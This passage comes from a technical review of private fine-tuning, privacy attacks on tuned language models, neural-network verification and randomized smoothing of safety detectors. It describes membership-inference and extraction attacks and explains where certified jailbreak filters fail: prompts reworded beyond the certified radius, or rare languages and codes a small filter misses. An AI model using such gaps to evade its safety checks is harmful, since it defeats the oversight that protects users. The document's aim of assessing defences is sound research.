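where η is the learning rate, d the number of trainable parameters, σ the noise multiplier, C the clipping limit and β a limit on how sharply the loss curves. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the sharpest curvature in every direction. Freezing parameters reduces d, but it also discards whatever those parameters could have learned.

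Their experiments show that LoRA can discard too much. At ε = 5, RoBERTa-Large averaged 74.9% on four classification tasks with LoRA and 74.8% with full fine-tuning. OPT-350M, a small open model from Meta, averaged 58.4% with LoRA and 65.0% with full fine-tuning. Sha and colleagues raised the averages to 76.1% for RoBERTa-Large and 67.3% for OPT-350M by training only the layers that best tolerated simulated noise. They chose the layers using synthetic text generated with ε = 0.3, so they could try many combinations without using more of the privacy budget.

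### One noisy number per update

*Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduces DP-ZO, a method that uses no gradients. Each step works as follows.

1. Draw a random direction z in the space of trainable parameters.
2. For each example, measure the loss after moving the parameters a small distance φ along z, and again after moving them the same distance the other way. Clip the difference between the two losses to the range from −C to C.
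3. Add up the clipped differences, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and divide by 2φ times the batch size.
4. Multiply the result by the learning rate and move the parameters that far against z.

The direction doesn't depend on the data, so the program only has to add noise to one number. It also needs no backward pass, which saves a lot of memory. With texts of 2,048 tokens and a model of 2.7 billion parameters, DP-ZO used 15.6 GB, while every version of DP-SGD in the comparison ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU.

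However, DP-ZO learns slowly because each step uses only one random direction. It was about as accurate as DP-SGD with 1,000 training examples, but with the full 104,743 examples of a question-answering task, it reached 79.9% on a small model, compared with 87.4% for DP-SGD.

### How well do large models do?

The largest private fine-tuning runs with published scores seem to be from 2022 and 2024. The GPT-3 row comes from He et al. and the other rows from Tang et al., who used DP-ZO. All the private results use LoRA with ε = 1.

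| Model | Task and measure | No fine-tuning | Private | Not private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | summarizing chats, ROUGE-1 | 27.4 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| OPT-66B | answering questions on a passage, F1 | – | 84.1 | 87.5 |
| OPT-13B | answering questions on a passage, F1 | 46.2 | 82.3 | 86.9 |
| Mistral-7B | answering questions on a passage, F1 | 68.4 | 89.8 | – |

ROUGE-1 and F1 both measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. On the passage task, privacy lowered the score by 5.7 points for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and by 3.4 points for OPT-66B. Mistral-7B beat both OPT models in the table despite having only 7 billion parameters, so the quality of the starting model mattered more here than its parameter count.

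A strict privacy budget can remove most of the benefit of fine-tuning. At ε = 0.25, GPT-3 scored 42.0, no better than the 42.1 it scored without fine-tuning but with four examples in its prompt. More data helps private training much more than ordinary training. When Tang and colleagues increased the training set for OPT-13B from 250 to 5,000 examples, the private score rose from 74.9 to 84.3, while the non-private score rose only from 86.4 to 86.9.

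Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. One of them, *Bigger Is Not Better Under Differential Privacy*, reports a failure. Su, Guo and colleagues used LoRA to privately fine-tune two models that take images and text. The three-billion-parameter model stayed close to its non-private performance, but the 11-billion-parameter model barely learned at any budget from ε = 1 to ε = 1,000. Noise is an unlikely cause, because there is very little of it at ε = 1,000. Su and colleagues kept the learning rate and clipping limit fixed, and those settings may have been wrong for the larger model. Given this and the counterexamples of GPT-3 and OPT-66B, the result is weak evidence that size itself is the problem.

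Private fine-tuning may also damage what a model already knows. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Gemma model's accuracy dropped by 70%, 10% and 30% on three general benchmarks. But *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports no noticeable drop on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. The Gemma run used a low noise level, so the harm may have come from the other training settings.

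### The case against public pretraining

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (*Position*, 2022) argue that developers shouldn't call a model private if they protect only its fine-tuning data. A researcher may put contact details on a paper so that readers can ask about it, and someone else may post a stranger's details by mistake. Anyone can read both on the web, but neither the researcher nor the stranger agreed to let a company train a model on them. If the model reveals them, the company can only explain that the details weren't in the dataset it chose to protect.

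*VaultGemma* makes a similar argument for private pretraining and warns of "a false sense of security". Private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model has already memorized, and attackers can search public weights for as long as they like. Marek and colleagues tested private fine-tuning on the open model Pythia 1B. After most methods, the model could still reproduce more than 460 memorized samples of its pretraining text. The most protective method at ε = 0.1 only reduced the number to about 430.

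Tramèr and colleagues also think that benchmarks exaggerate how well the approach works. Researchers often pretrain an image classifier on ImageNet and privately fine-tune it on CIFAR-10, but every CIFAR-10 category also occurs in ImageNet. The model can already recognize a cat, and private training only has to adapt it to blurrier pictures. Real private data, such as medical records, may look much less like anything on the web. Without fine-tuning for the task, a leading image model scored 59.6% on a medical test, barely better than guessing.

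There is some evidence of the same problem with text. *SynBench* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on four datasets. LoRA did better at every ε on the two that showed no sign of having been in the pretraining data, and mostly did worse on the other two. Full fine-tuning may have helped the model recall text it had already memorized. A benchmark built from text the model saw in pretraining could therefore favour the wrong method for a hospital.

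Few people can run very large models on their own devices. A bank that uses a privately fine-tuned trillion-parameter model would probably send its customers' questions to a cloud provider, and DP for the training data does not hide those questions.

### What do defenders reply?

Ganesh and Charles chose to study fine-tuning because DP may be too expensive for the full training of a large model, and because the private data is more likely to be in the fine-tuning set. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that the public pretraining data need not resemble the private data or have labels, and that several language models lost only a little accuracy when fine-tuned with DP.

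Defenders can also make a narrower claim. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a Google talk, defines the goal as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction. The mathematics supports that claim, because the guarantee for the fine-tuning records holds whatever the starting model has memorized.

The two sides therefore disagree more about what counts as "private" than about the proof. Tramèr et al. accept that the approach could work with pretraining data that carries little risk or comes with explicit consent, but it is unclear whether such data would be enough to train a strong model. He et al., who fine-tuned GPT-3, advised against deploying a model like theirs without a careful privacy audit. A developer could instead privately fine-tune VaultGemma. Both pretraining and fine-tuning would then have a privacy guarantee, but the model would be much weaker.

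### Attacks on privately fine-tuned models

Marek and colleagues presented their benchmark of such attacks at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested nine models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, mainly Pythia 1B. Most of the models had trained on the Pile, a public collection, so the researchers could choose fine-tuning data with a known relation to the pretraining data:

- books that were in the pretraining data;
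- books, computer code and Enron emails from the same sources that were not in it;
- chat conversations and German Wikipedia articles, which differ more from the Pile.

They compared four fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning changes all one billion parameters, LoRA trains about one million, and head tuning changes only the last layer (100 million). Prefix tuning trains 130 million parameters that act like extra text in front of the input. They matched the validation loss across methods so that no method would look safe just because it had learned less.

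The strongest attack used a "shadow" model, which the attacker trains in the same way as the target model and on similar data. The attacker checks whether the target model assigns a text an unusually high probability compared with the shadow model. The table shows the attack's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.50.

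| Method | Pile-like data, ε = 8 | Pile-like data, ε = 0.1 | Other data, ε = 8 | Other data, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Head tuning | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Exact overlap with the pretraining data made almost no difference. At ε = 8, the average AUC was 0.76 for books already seen in pretraining and 0.77 for new ones. Similarity seemed to matter more, since the attack did better on Pile-like data than on other data. A weaker attacker, who had only the public Pythia 1B for comparison, also did better on Pile-like data at ε = 8, with an AUC of 0.55 compared with 0.51 on other data. The differences are small, though, and only two datasets represent "other data".

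LoRA was the most consistent method. On computer code at ε = 8, LoRA and full fine-tuning predicted text equally well, but the attack's AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning. LoRA also resisted attempts to extract planted secrets. The paper's results section describes prefix tuning as the most vulnerable to extraction, but its discussion describes it as the least vulnerable. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning both offered good trade-offs, while prefix tuning lost a lot of accuracy.

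Some of the numbers for ε = 0.1 are too high to come from leakage alone. To rank a training text above another text, an attacker must in effect distinguish two datasets in which the texts have swapped places. A swap counts as two changes, so the odds of a correct ranking are at most e^0.2, or 1.22 to 1, if δ is negligible. The AUC should therefore be at most 0.55, but it reached 0.80 for full fine-tuning on code. The training and comparison texts may have differed in some other way, the shadow model may have trained on the comparison texts, or the private training may have had an error. Marek and colleagues recommend ε below 0.1 for practical protection, but these results are a poor basis for such a precise threshold.

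The comparison between methods also depends on their settings. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) shows that models with the same ε and δ can memorize very different amounts depending on choices such as the learning rate and batch size. Versions of LoRA can also differ in how well they resist attacks. In *Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, Kunwar and colleagues (2026) replaced LoRA's two matrices with a chain of smaller arrays that had 7.6 times fewer parameters on average. On GPT-2 and the Enron emails, relaxing the budget from ε = 0.5 to ε = 5 raised an attack's AUC from 0.52 to 0.58 with LoRA but left it near 0.52 with the smaller version.

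### Can a developer avoid training the large model privately?

Three approaches keep DP-SGD away from the large model. None of them protects the data that went into the public models they rely on.

| Approach | What has a guarantee | How the cost depends on the large model's size |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | the private texts that shaped it | private training depends only on the generator's size; the large model trains normally |
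| Private prediction | the private training data, if users see only outputs | every token needs a pass through several models |
| A small private model beside a large public one | the small model's fine-tuning data | private training depends only on the small model's size |

A developer can make synthetic text by fine-tuning a generator with DP and having it write new documents. Any model can then train on these documents without DP, because post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee. *How to DP-fy Your Data* concludes that this method gives the best text if there is enough private data and compute. The generator may not have to be large. *SynBench* compared Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. Without DP, larger generators generally produced more useful data, but with DP they often didn't. On one dataset, the smallest model did best at every ε up to 4.

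Private Evolution makes synthetic text without training a generator. A public model writes candidate texts, and each private record counts as a vote for the candidates most similar to it. The program adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the candidates with the highest counts and prompts the public model for variations on them. The noise doesn't depend on the model's size, so this works even with a trillion-parameter model that the developer can only use through a company's API. But the public model must already be able to write something close to the private texts.

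Synthetic text has the same trouble with rare facts as private pretraining, since a phone number found in only one record should hardly ever appear in the output. The writing can also get worse, as *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) found with models of up to 14 billion parameters. That study used batches of only 8 or 16 examples, and larger batches would probably have done less damage.

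### Paying for privacy with every token

Private prediction protects the model's answers and keeps its weights secret. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes PMixED, which uses one public model and several "experts", each a complete language model trained on private data. For each new token, every expert produces a probability distribution. PMixED moves each distribution towards the public model's until the two differ by no more than a fixed amount, then averages the results and draws a token from the average.

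Each token uses part of the privacy budget. With a total of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the advanced composition theorem allows an ε of about 0.01 per token for 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0003 per token for a million. PMixED saves some of the budget by using a random subset of experts for each token. But for longer outputs, the program must still keep the experts closer to the public model, so they contribute less. A popular chatbot can write a million tokens quickly, so private prediction is better suited to a limited number of short answers. It would also take a lot of computation at a trillion parameters, because ten separate experts and a public model would need 11 times as much per token as one model.

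The private data may also be in the prompt. *DP-Fusion* (2025) limits how much a chosen set of tokens in the prompt, such as the names in a medical letter, can influence what the model writes. This lets someone paraphrase a sensitive document with a guaranteed limit on how much the paraphrase reveals about the names, but it doesn't protect any training data.

### A small private model as a helper

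A developer can also fine-tune a small model with DP and leave the large one unchanged. For instance, a company could train a small model with DP on old support messages to sort new ones by topic, then have a large public model write the replies. The DP guarantee covers the old messages, but the company still shows each new message to the large model.

*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) presents POST, a method for transferring soft prompts from a small model to a large one. A soft prompt is a short series of trainable vectors that a model reads before the user's text. Training one normally requires backward passes through the whole model. With POST, the user trains the prompt on the small model, with DP if desired, and then adapts it to the large model using only public data. The large model's owner never sees the private data. The adaptation still requires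 computation on the large model, but no clipping or noise.

### Learning privately from user feedback

Chatbots also learn from people's preferences. In the usual method, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. The comparisons can reveal what users asked and what they think.

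*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies DP only to the reward model. Training the chatbot against this model is post-processing, as long as the developer doesn't use private prompts at that stage. A trillion-parameter chatbot could therefore learn from a smaller private reward model without DP-SGD. Cho and Sun tested the method only on Gemma-2B-IT, which has two billion parameters, and it did better than earlier private methods at a range of privacy budgets.

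*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a method for training the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It reports results comparable to non-private training on several benchmarks. The guarantee covers each comparison separately, so it is weaker for a user who contributes hundreds. Protecting the preferences isn't enough when the conversations themselves are sensitive. *PrivMedChat* (2026), on medical chatbots, therefore applies DP throughout fine-tuning and uses LoRA to limit the computing resources needed.

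## Can a very large model be verified from its weights?

No current method can verify a trillion-parameter language model from its weights. A verifier uses a model's parameters to prove that the output stays within some limit for every input in a given set, without running the model on each one. The largest network in the field's 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark used models with about 70,000 parameters. More chips could hold larger models, but the bounds for a deep transformer are too loose to prove much, and nobody has mathematically defined the harmful outputs that a proof should rule out.

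### Bound propagation on two neurons

Take a safety detector with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anywhere between −1 and 1. Its two neurons calculate

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The detector's score is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, and it flags an input if the score is above zero. The task is to prove that it flags every permitted input.

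Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and the lower bound on the score is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The proof fails because this method treats the two neurons as independent, but they can't both reach 2 at once, since h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

CROWN, the method behind most leading verifiers, keeps track of such connections by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). Here that is z/2 + 1 for both neurons, and adding the two lines gives

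h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, so the sum is at most 3 and the score is at least −0.5. This bound is tighter but still doesn't prove the property. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on a ReLU. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the values of α that give the tightest final bound, as LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

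Branch-and-bound completes the verification by splitting the problem into cases. Once the sign of a neuron's input is fixed, its ReLU is linear, so it needs no approximation.

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2.
- If neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ + x₂ is not negative but x₁ − x₂ is, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 2.

The score is at least 0.5 in every case, so the detector flags every permitted input.

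### How hard is exact verification?

Only neurons whose input could have either sign need to be split into two cases, but n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recount in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The proof translates into networks a logic problem called 3-SAT, in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions.

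VNN-COMP includes networks built from 3-SAT problems. Each input stands for one true-or-false variable. One output reaches 1 if all the problem's conditions hold, and a second output rises above zero if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that always gave a correct answer quickly for such networks could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

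Trained networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. But size can make verification harder, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN reached a 1,000-second limit on 6.6% of images for one such image classifier and on 14.3% for a wider version of the same design. The width made no difference when the permitted changes to the image were four times as large.

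Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. LeCates and Wu note that the leading tools calculate with rounded numbers, so their guarantees hold only up to rounding errors.

### Why transformers are harder

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, and CROWN handles this multiplication exactly. Attention, however, multiplies uncertain values by each other. It computes how much one token should draw on another by multiplying the entries of the first token's query vector by those of the second token's key vector, and both vectors depend on the input.

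Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k both lie between −1 and 1. Their product is at most 1, but the usual linear upper bound is q − k + 1, which reaches 3. In general, this bound exceeds the true product by

(q − lowest q) × (highest k − k).

If looser bounds from earlier layers double both ranges, the error can grow fourfold, while the error for a ReLU would only double.

A second valid bound in this example is k − q + 1. Using the smaller of the two at every point would be tighter, but the result would not be linear, and carrying both bounds through the later layers would make the number of cases grow exponentially. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) instead uses a weighted average of the two, with an adjustable weight for each product. Equal weights give a bound of 1 here.

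Liu and colleagues tested the new method on models that classify film and business reviews, with one to six layers, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The attacker could move the vector of a single word by a limited distance. On the six-layer models, the new method proved robustness for distances up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. The two methods differed little on one-layer models. The average time per problem on six-layer film-review models rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. They report only the largest distance they could verify, so it's unclear how many real word substitutions the proofs cover.

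Attention then uses a softmax to turn the scores s₁, …, s_K for K tokens into weights. The verifier has an interval for each score and needs the lowest possible value of a weighted average,

(c₁e^(s₁) + … + c_K e^(s_K)) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that the minimum always occurs with each score at either the top or bottom of its interval. The tokens with the smallest c get their highest scores and the rest get their lowest, so after sorting the tokens by c, the verifier only has to find where to switch. For 128 tokens, it compares 129 candidates instead of 2¹²⁸. The table shows the percentage of images for which a proof succeeded.

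| Task | Largest change per pixel | CROWN | With the exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Ten kinds of clothing, full transformer block | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |

The digit rows cover only images the model classified correctly, while the clothing row covers all images, of which the model classified 70.8% correctly. The improvement is large, but it was measured on very easy tasks with single-block models. On artificial attention problems, the method certified 18% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. A better softmax formula can't fix this, because the new bound is provably the tightest possible given only a separate interval for each score. Further progress would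 need information about how the scores vary together.

Errors also build up with depth, since each layer starts from the loose bounds of the layer before. If each of 60 layers doubled the width of the bounds, the final interval would be 10¹⁸ times too wide. In a mixture-of-experts model, if the bounds don't settle which experts the router will choose, the verifier must also cover every set of experts that a token might reach, and there are 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 128.

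### What can more GPUs do?

In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two training methods, tensor parallelism and full sharding, to verification, using two 48 GB GPUs. Both methods split the stored weights between the GPUs, and tensor parallelism also splits the calculations. The table shows peak memory per GPU.

| Network | Technique | One GPU | Two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, about a billion parameters | tensor parallelism | 26.8 GB | 13.5 GB |
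| Four layers of 8,192 neurons | full sharding | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| Eight layers of 4,096 neurons | full sharding | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
| ResNet-large, an image classifier | full sharding | 4.61 GB | 4.64 GB |

The first three rows give the memory needed to calculate bounds, and the paper doesn't report whether those bounds proved anything. For ResNet-large, which has about 95 MB of weights, the verifier proved a robustness property without splitting any cases. Full sharding also ran correctly on a two-block vision transformer with 75,000 parameters. The paper reports no time savings.

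Tensor parallelism saved the most memory but loosened the bounds, because the program avoided extra communication by using simple interval bounds for some neurons inside the divided layers. The result matched the single-GPU bounds almost exactly for a 256×2 digit classifier, but the lower bound was off by up to 5.6 for the deeper 256×4 version and by 792 for 256×6. Full sharding gave exactly the same bounds as one GPU but saved no memory during branch-and-bound, where the adjustable slopes (the α values) for the digit classifier took up about 1.5 GB, a thousand times as much as its weights.

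Verifying a trillion-parameter model would take far more memory and computation, but probably not an impossible amount. CROWN tightens the bounds on a layer by tracing each of its uncertain neurons back to the input. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 16,384 neurons per token, this takes up to 16 million backward passes for one layer. By a rough count, repeating this for 60 layers in a model with 49 billion active parameters would take a few times 10²² operations per prompt, less than 1% of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

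More chips can solve this part of the problem, but they do little about loose bounds. In the worst case, splitting each additional uncertain neuron doubles the number of subproblems, so a thousand times as many chips would handle only about ten more neurons in the same time. Better mathematics can help more. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that, on one small attention block, branch-and-bound with a 600-second limit certified 50.0% of cases, while the exact softmax bound certified 62.5% in less than a tenth of a second per case.

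### Which property should the verifier prove?

A language model first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. Most verifiers prove robustness for every vector within a small distance of the original, but almost none of those vectors belong to a real token. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a region may contain few meaningful words. These proofs also don't cover rewording a prompt, which changes the number and order of its tokens.

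The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP uses actual rewordings of sentences. Some versions of each sentence have changed characters or words, and others come from a language model asked to rewrite it. The benchmark draws the smallest box around the embeddings of all the versions, and the verifier proves that a classifier gives the same answer throughout that box. One set of sentences asks whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other asks for medical advice.

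This is closer to the real problem, but a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the box may contain sentences with a different meaning. The proof covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, but not Sentence-BERT, the much larger model that produces the embeddings.

Even with a perfect description of the inputs, a proof would need an exact statement of what the output must satisfy. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network to recognize one. Harmful output is similarly hard to define exactly. A developer could use a second model to judge harm, but the proof would then be about that model's scores, including the mistaken ones.

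Narrower rules, such as a ban on printing a particular email address, are easier to state. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates guaranteed bounds on a model's output distribution for tests of privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language, on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It runs the model forward and follows the most probable continuations first. No more than 1,000 complete answers can each have a probability above 0.1%, so the search can be manageable for a single prompt. It doesn't have to bound the network's behaviour over a whole region of inputs, so it avoids the looseness that builds up when such bounds are calculated through a transformer. However, its result doesn't apply to a reworded prompt.

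### Could a verifier just query the model?

Checking every prompt separately is infeasible for all but the shortest prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that sees only the model's answers must, in the worst case, try every prompt. Suppose it has tried all but one and every answer was safe. A model that is safe everywhere and a model that fails only on the last prompt would have given identical answers so far, so the verifier can't rule out a failure without trying that prompt too.

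The argument assumes that the model could be any function and that the proof must be certain. It may not apply if the verifier uses the weights or covers a smaller, structured set of prompts. It also doesn't apply to certificates from random sampling, which have a small chance of error.

### Training models to be less sensitive

A different approach is to build the network so that its output can't change quickly. A function f is K-Lipschitz if

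‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. If a detector's score is 0.5 above its threshold and K is 2, no change of size less than 0.25 can stop it from flagging the input. The developer calculates K once from the weights, and after that each certificate takes only one run of the model. This makes the method attractive for very large networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports image classifiers with billions of parameters whose certified accuracy was still improving with size.

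Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant K if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes. Because attention multiplies two parts of the input, a small change in one has a larger effect when the other is large. Layer normalization keeps the values in a fixed range, but it is itself extremely sensitive when a token's values are nearly equal. Researchers have tried replacing both components with less sensitive versions. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, nobody has yet certified a transformer against input changes as large as those certified for convolutional image models.

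*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse and Hess, 2025) measured how much accuracy language models lose under such bounds. With a Lipschitz bound K below 10, a transformer with 145 million parameters predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. The method matched the ordinary model only with K = 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to certify anything. The model's real sensitivity may be far lower, but a certificate can only use a proven bound. This one is loose because it multiplies the bounds of successive layers, which assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can.

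Agarwal and colleagues also object that a Lipschitz bound measures distance between embeddings instead of differences in text, and that it forces attention to spread out when a task may require the model to focus sharply on one token. LipsLev, a method described in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), partly answers the first objection by measuring distance as the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. If the gap between two labels' scores changes by at most 1 per edit, a gap of 2.5 certifies that no two edits can change the answer. But LipsLev works with convolutional text classifiers, which don't use attention.

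### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the model into a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with a fixed number of states. Each token moves numerical weights between the states, and the final weights give the text's probability. Algorithms already exist for comparing automata and checking their properties.

The translation first rewrites a single attention layer as a recurrent network that keeps running totals of the softmax numerator and denominator. It then builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length, and fills it with the recurrent network's outputs. If the table has rank r, meaning that r rows are enough to reconstruct all the others, an automaton with r states can reproduce the network exactly up to that length. Otherwise, the automaton approximates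 the network with a bounded error.

A real vocabulary makes the table far too large. With 100,000 tokens, it has 10²⁰ entries even when beginnings and endings are only two tokens each. Agarwal and colleagues say this exponential growth kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

The first step is also hard to extend to deeper models. The recurrent network needs the last token's query before it reads the first token. With one layer, a program could keep separate totals for every possible last token, but in later layers the query depends on the whole prompt.

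Agarwal and colleagues also describe a statistical test of whether a model's outputs match those of a known automaton. The test measures the total difference between the two probability distributions, so a model could pass while behaving quite differently on rare texts. An attacker can choose a rare prompt.

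## What can be certified by querying the model on altered inputs?

Randomized smoothing can certify, using only queries, that a model's yes-or-no answer stays the same when an attacker changes a few tokens of a prompt. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the prompt and uses the average or majority answer. This avoids the loose bounds that make verification from weights fail on deep transformers. But most attacks rewrite the whole prompt, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Developers can cover a wider range of prompts by sampling from a stated distribution, but the resulting guarantee doesn't hold against an attacker who chooses the prompt.

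### How hiding tokens leads to a proof

A safety detector outputs 1 if it classifies a request as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. To smooth the detector's output, a program copies the request, hides each token in the copy independently with probability β, and runs the detector on the copy. The smoothed score g(x) is the average output over all possible copies of request x, weighted by probability.

Now suppose an attacker replaces d tokens and so turns x into x′. Hide the same random positions in both. With probability β^d, this hides all d replaced tokens, which makes the two copies identical, so the detector gives the same answer. In every other case the answers differ by at most 1. Therefore

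|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ 1 − β^d.

The proof assumes nothing about the detector, which could have a thousand parameters or a trillion.

There are too many possible copies to average over, so the program estimates g(x) from a sample. Suppose the detector flags 100 copies out of 100. If g(x) were below 0.933, the chance of this would be below 0.933¹⁰⁰, or 0.1%, so g(x) is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence. With β = 0.9, replacing five tokens can lower g(x) by at most 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. It then stays above 0.52, so the detector still flags a majority of copies. With six replaced tokens, the lower bound drops to 0.46, which no longer guarantees a majority, so the certified radius is five tokens.

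The drawback is that the detector receives only a tenth of the request. The table shows the radius for other values of β, again assuming that the detector flags all 100 copies.

| β | Visible tokens in a 100-token request | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 11 |

Few detectors could recognize a harmful request every time from ten scattered tokens. More samples barely help, since even flagging all of a million copies would raise the radius at β = 0.9 only from five to six.

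### What would this cost at a trillion parameters?

Reading a prompt takes about two operations per active parameter per token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the totals are as follows.

| Model | One reading | 100 copies | A million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with 8 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49 billion active | 9.8 × 10¹³ | 9.8 × 10¹⁵ | 9.8 × 10¹⁹ |
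| A trillion parameters, all active | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |

Chen and colleagues used a million altered copies of each prompt. At that rate, certifying 100,000 prompts on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about as many operations as training the model. Skipping the hidden tokens could save up to 90% of those operations with β = 0.9. Certifying a chatbot's replies instead of a yes-or-no answer would take more computation, because the model would have to write a reply to every copy and a judge would have to check each one.

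The program also has to repeat this computation for every request, because it doesn't have the original of an attacked request and must estimate the smoothed score afresh. If five replaced tokens have pushed the score down to 0.52, a vote among 100 copies would flag the request only about 65% of the time. Raising this to 99.9% takes about 4,200 copies. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, already describes a few extra passes per query as a serious obstacle to deployment.

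Certifying a small filter in front of the large model takes much less compute. A filter with 500 million parameters could process 100 altered copies of a request with about as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses to process one. If the filter blocks a request, the large model never receives it, so the filter's certificate protects the whole system for that request and its certified variations.

Whether certifying the input filter is enough depends on what the developer wants to promise. The certificate only helps with harmful requests that the filter recognizes in the first place. A small filter may miss a harmful request in a rare language or a simple code that the large model can interpret. The large model can also produce something harmful in reply to an innocent question, which a certificate for the input filter doesn't cover.

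### Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM

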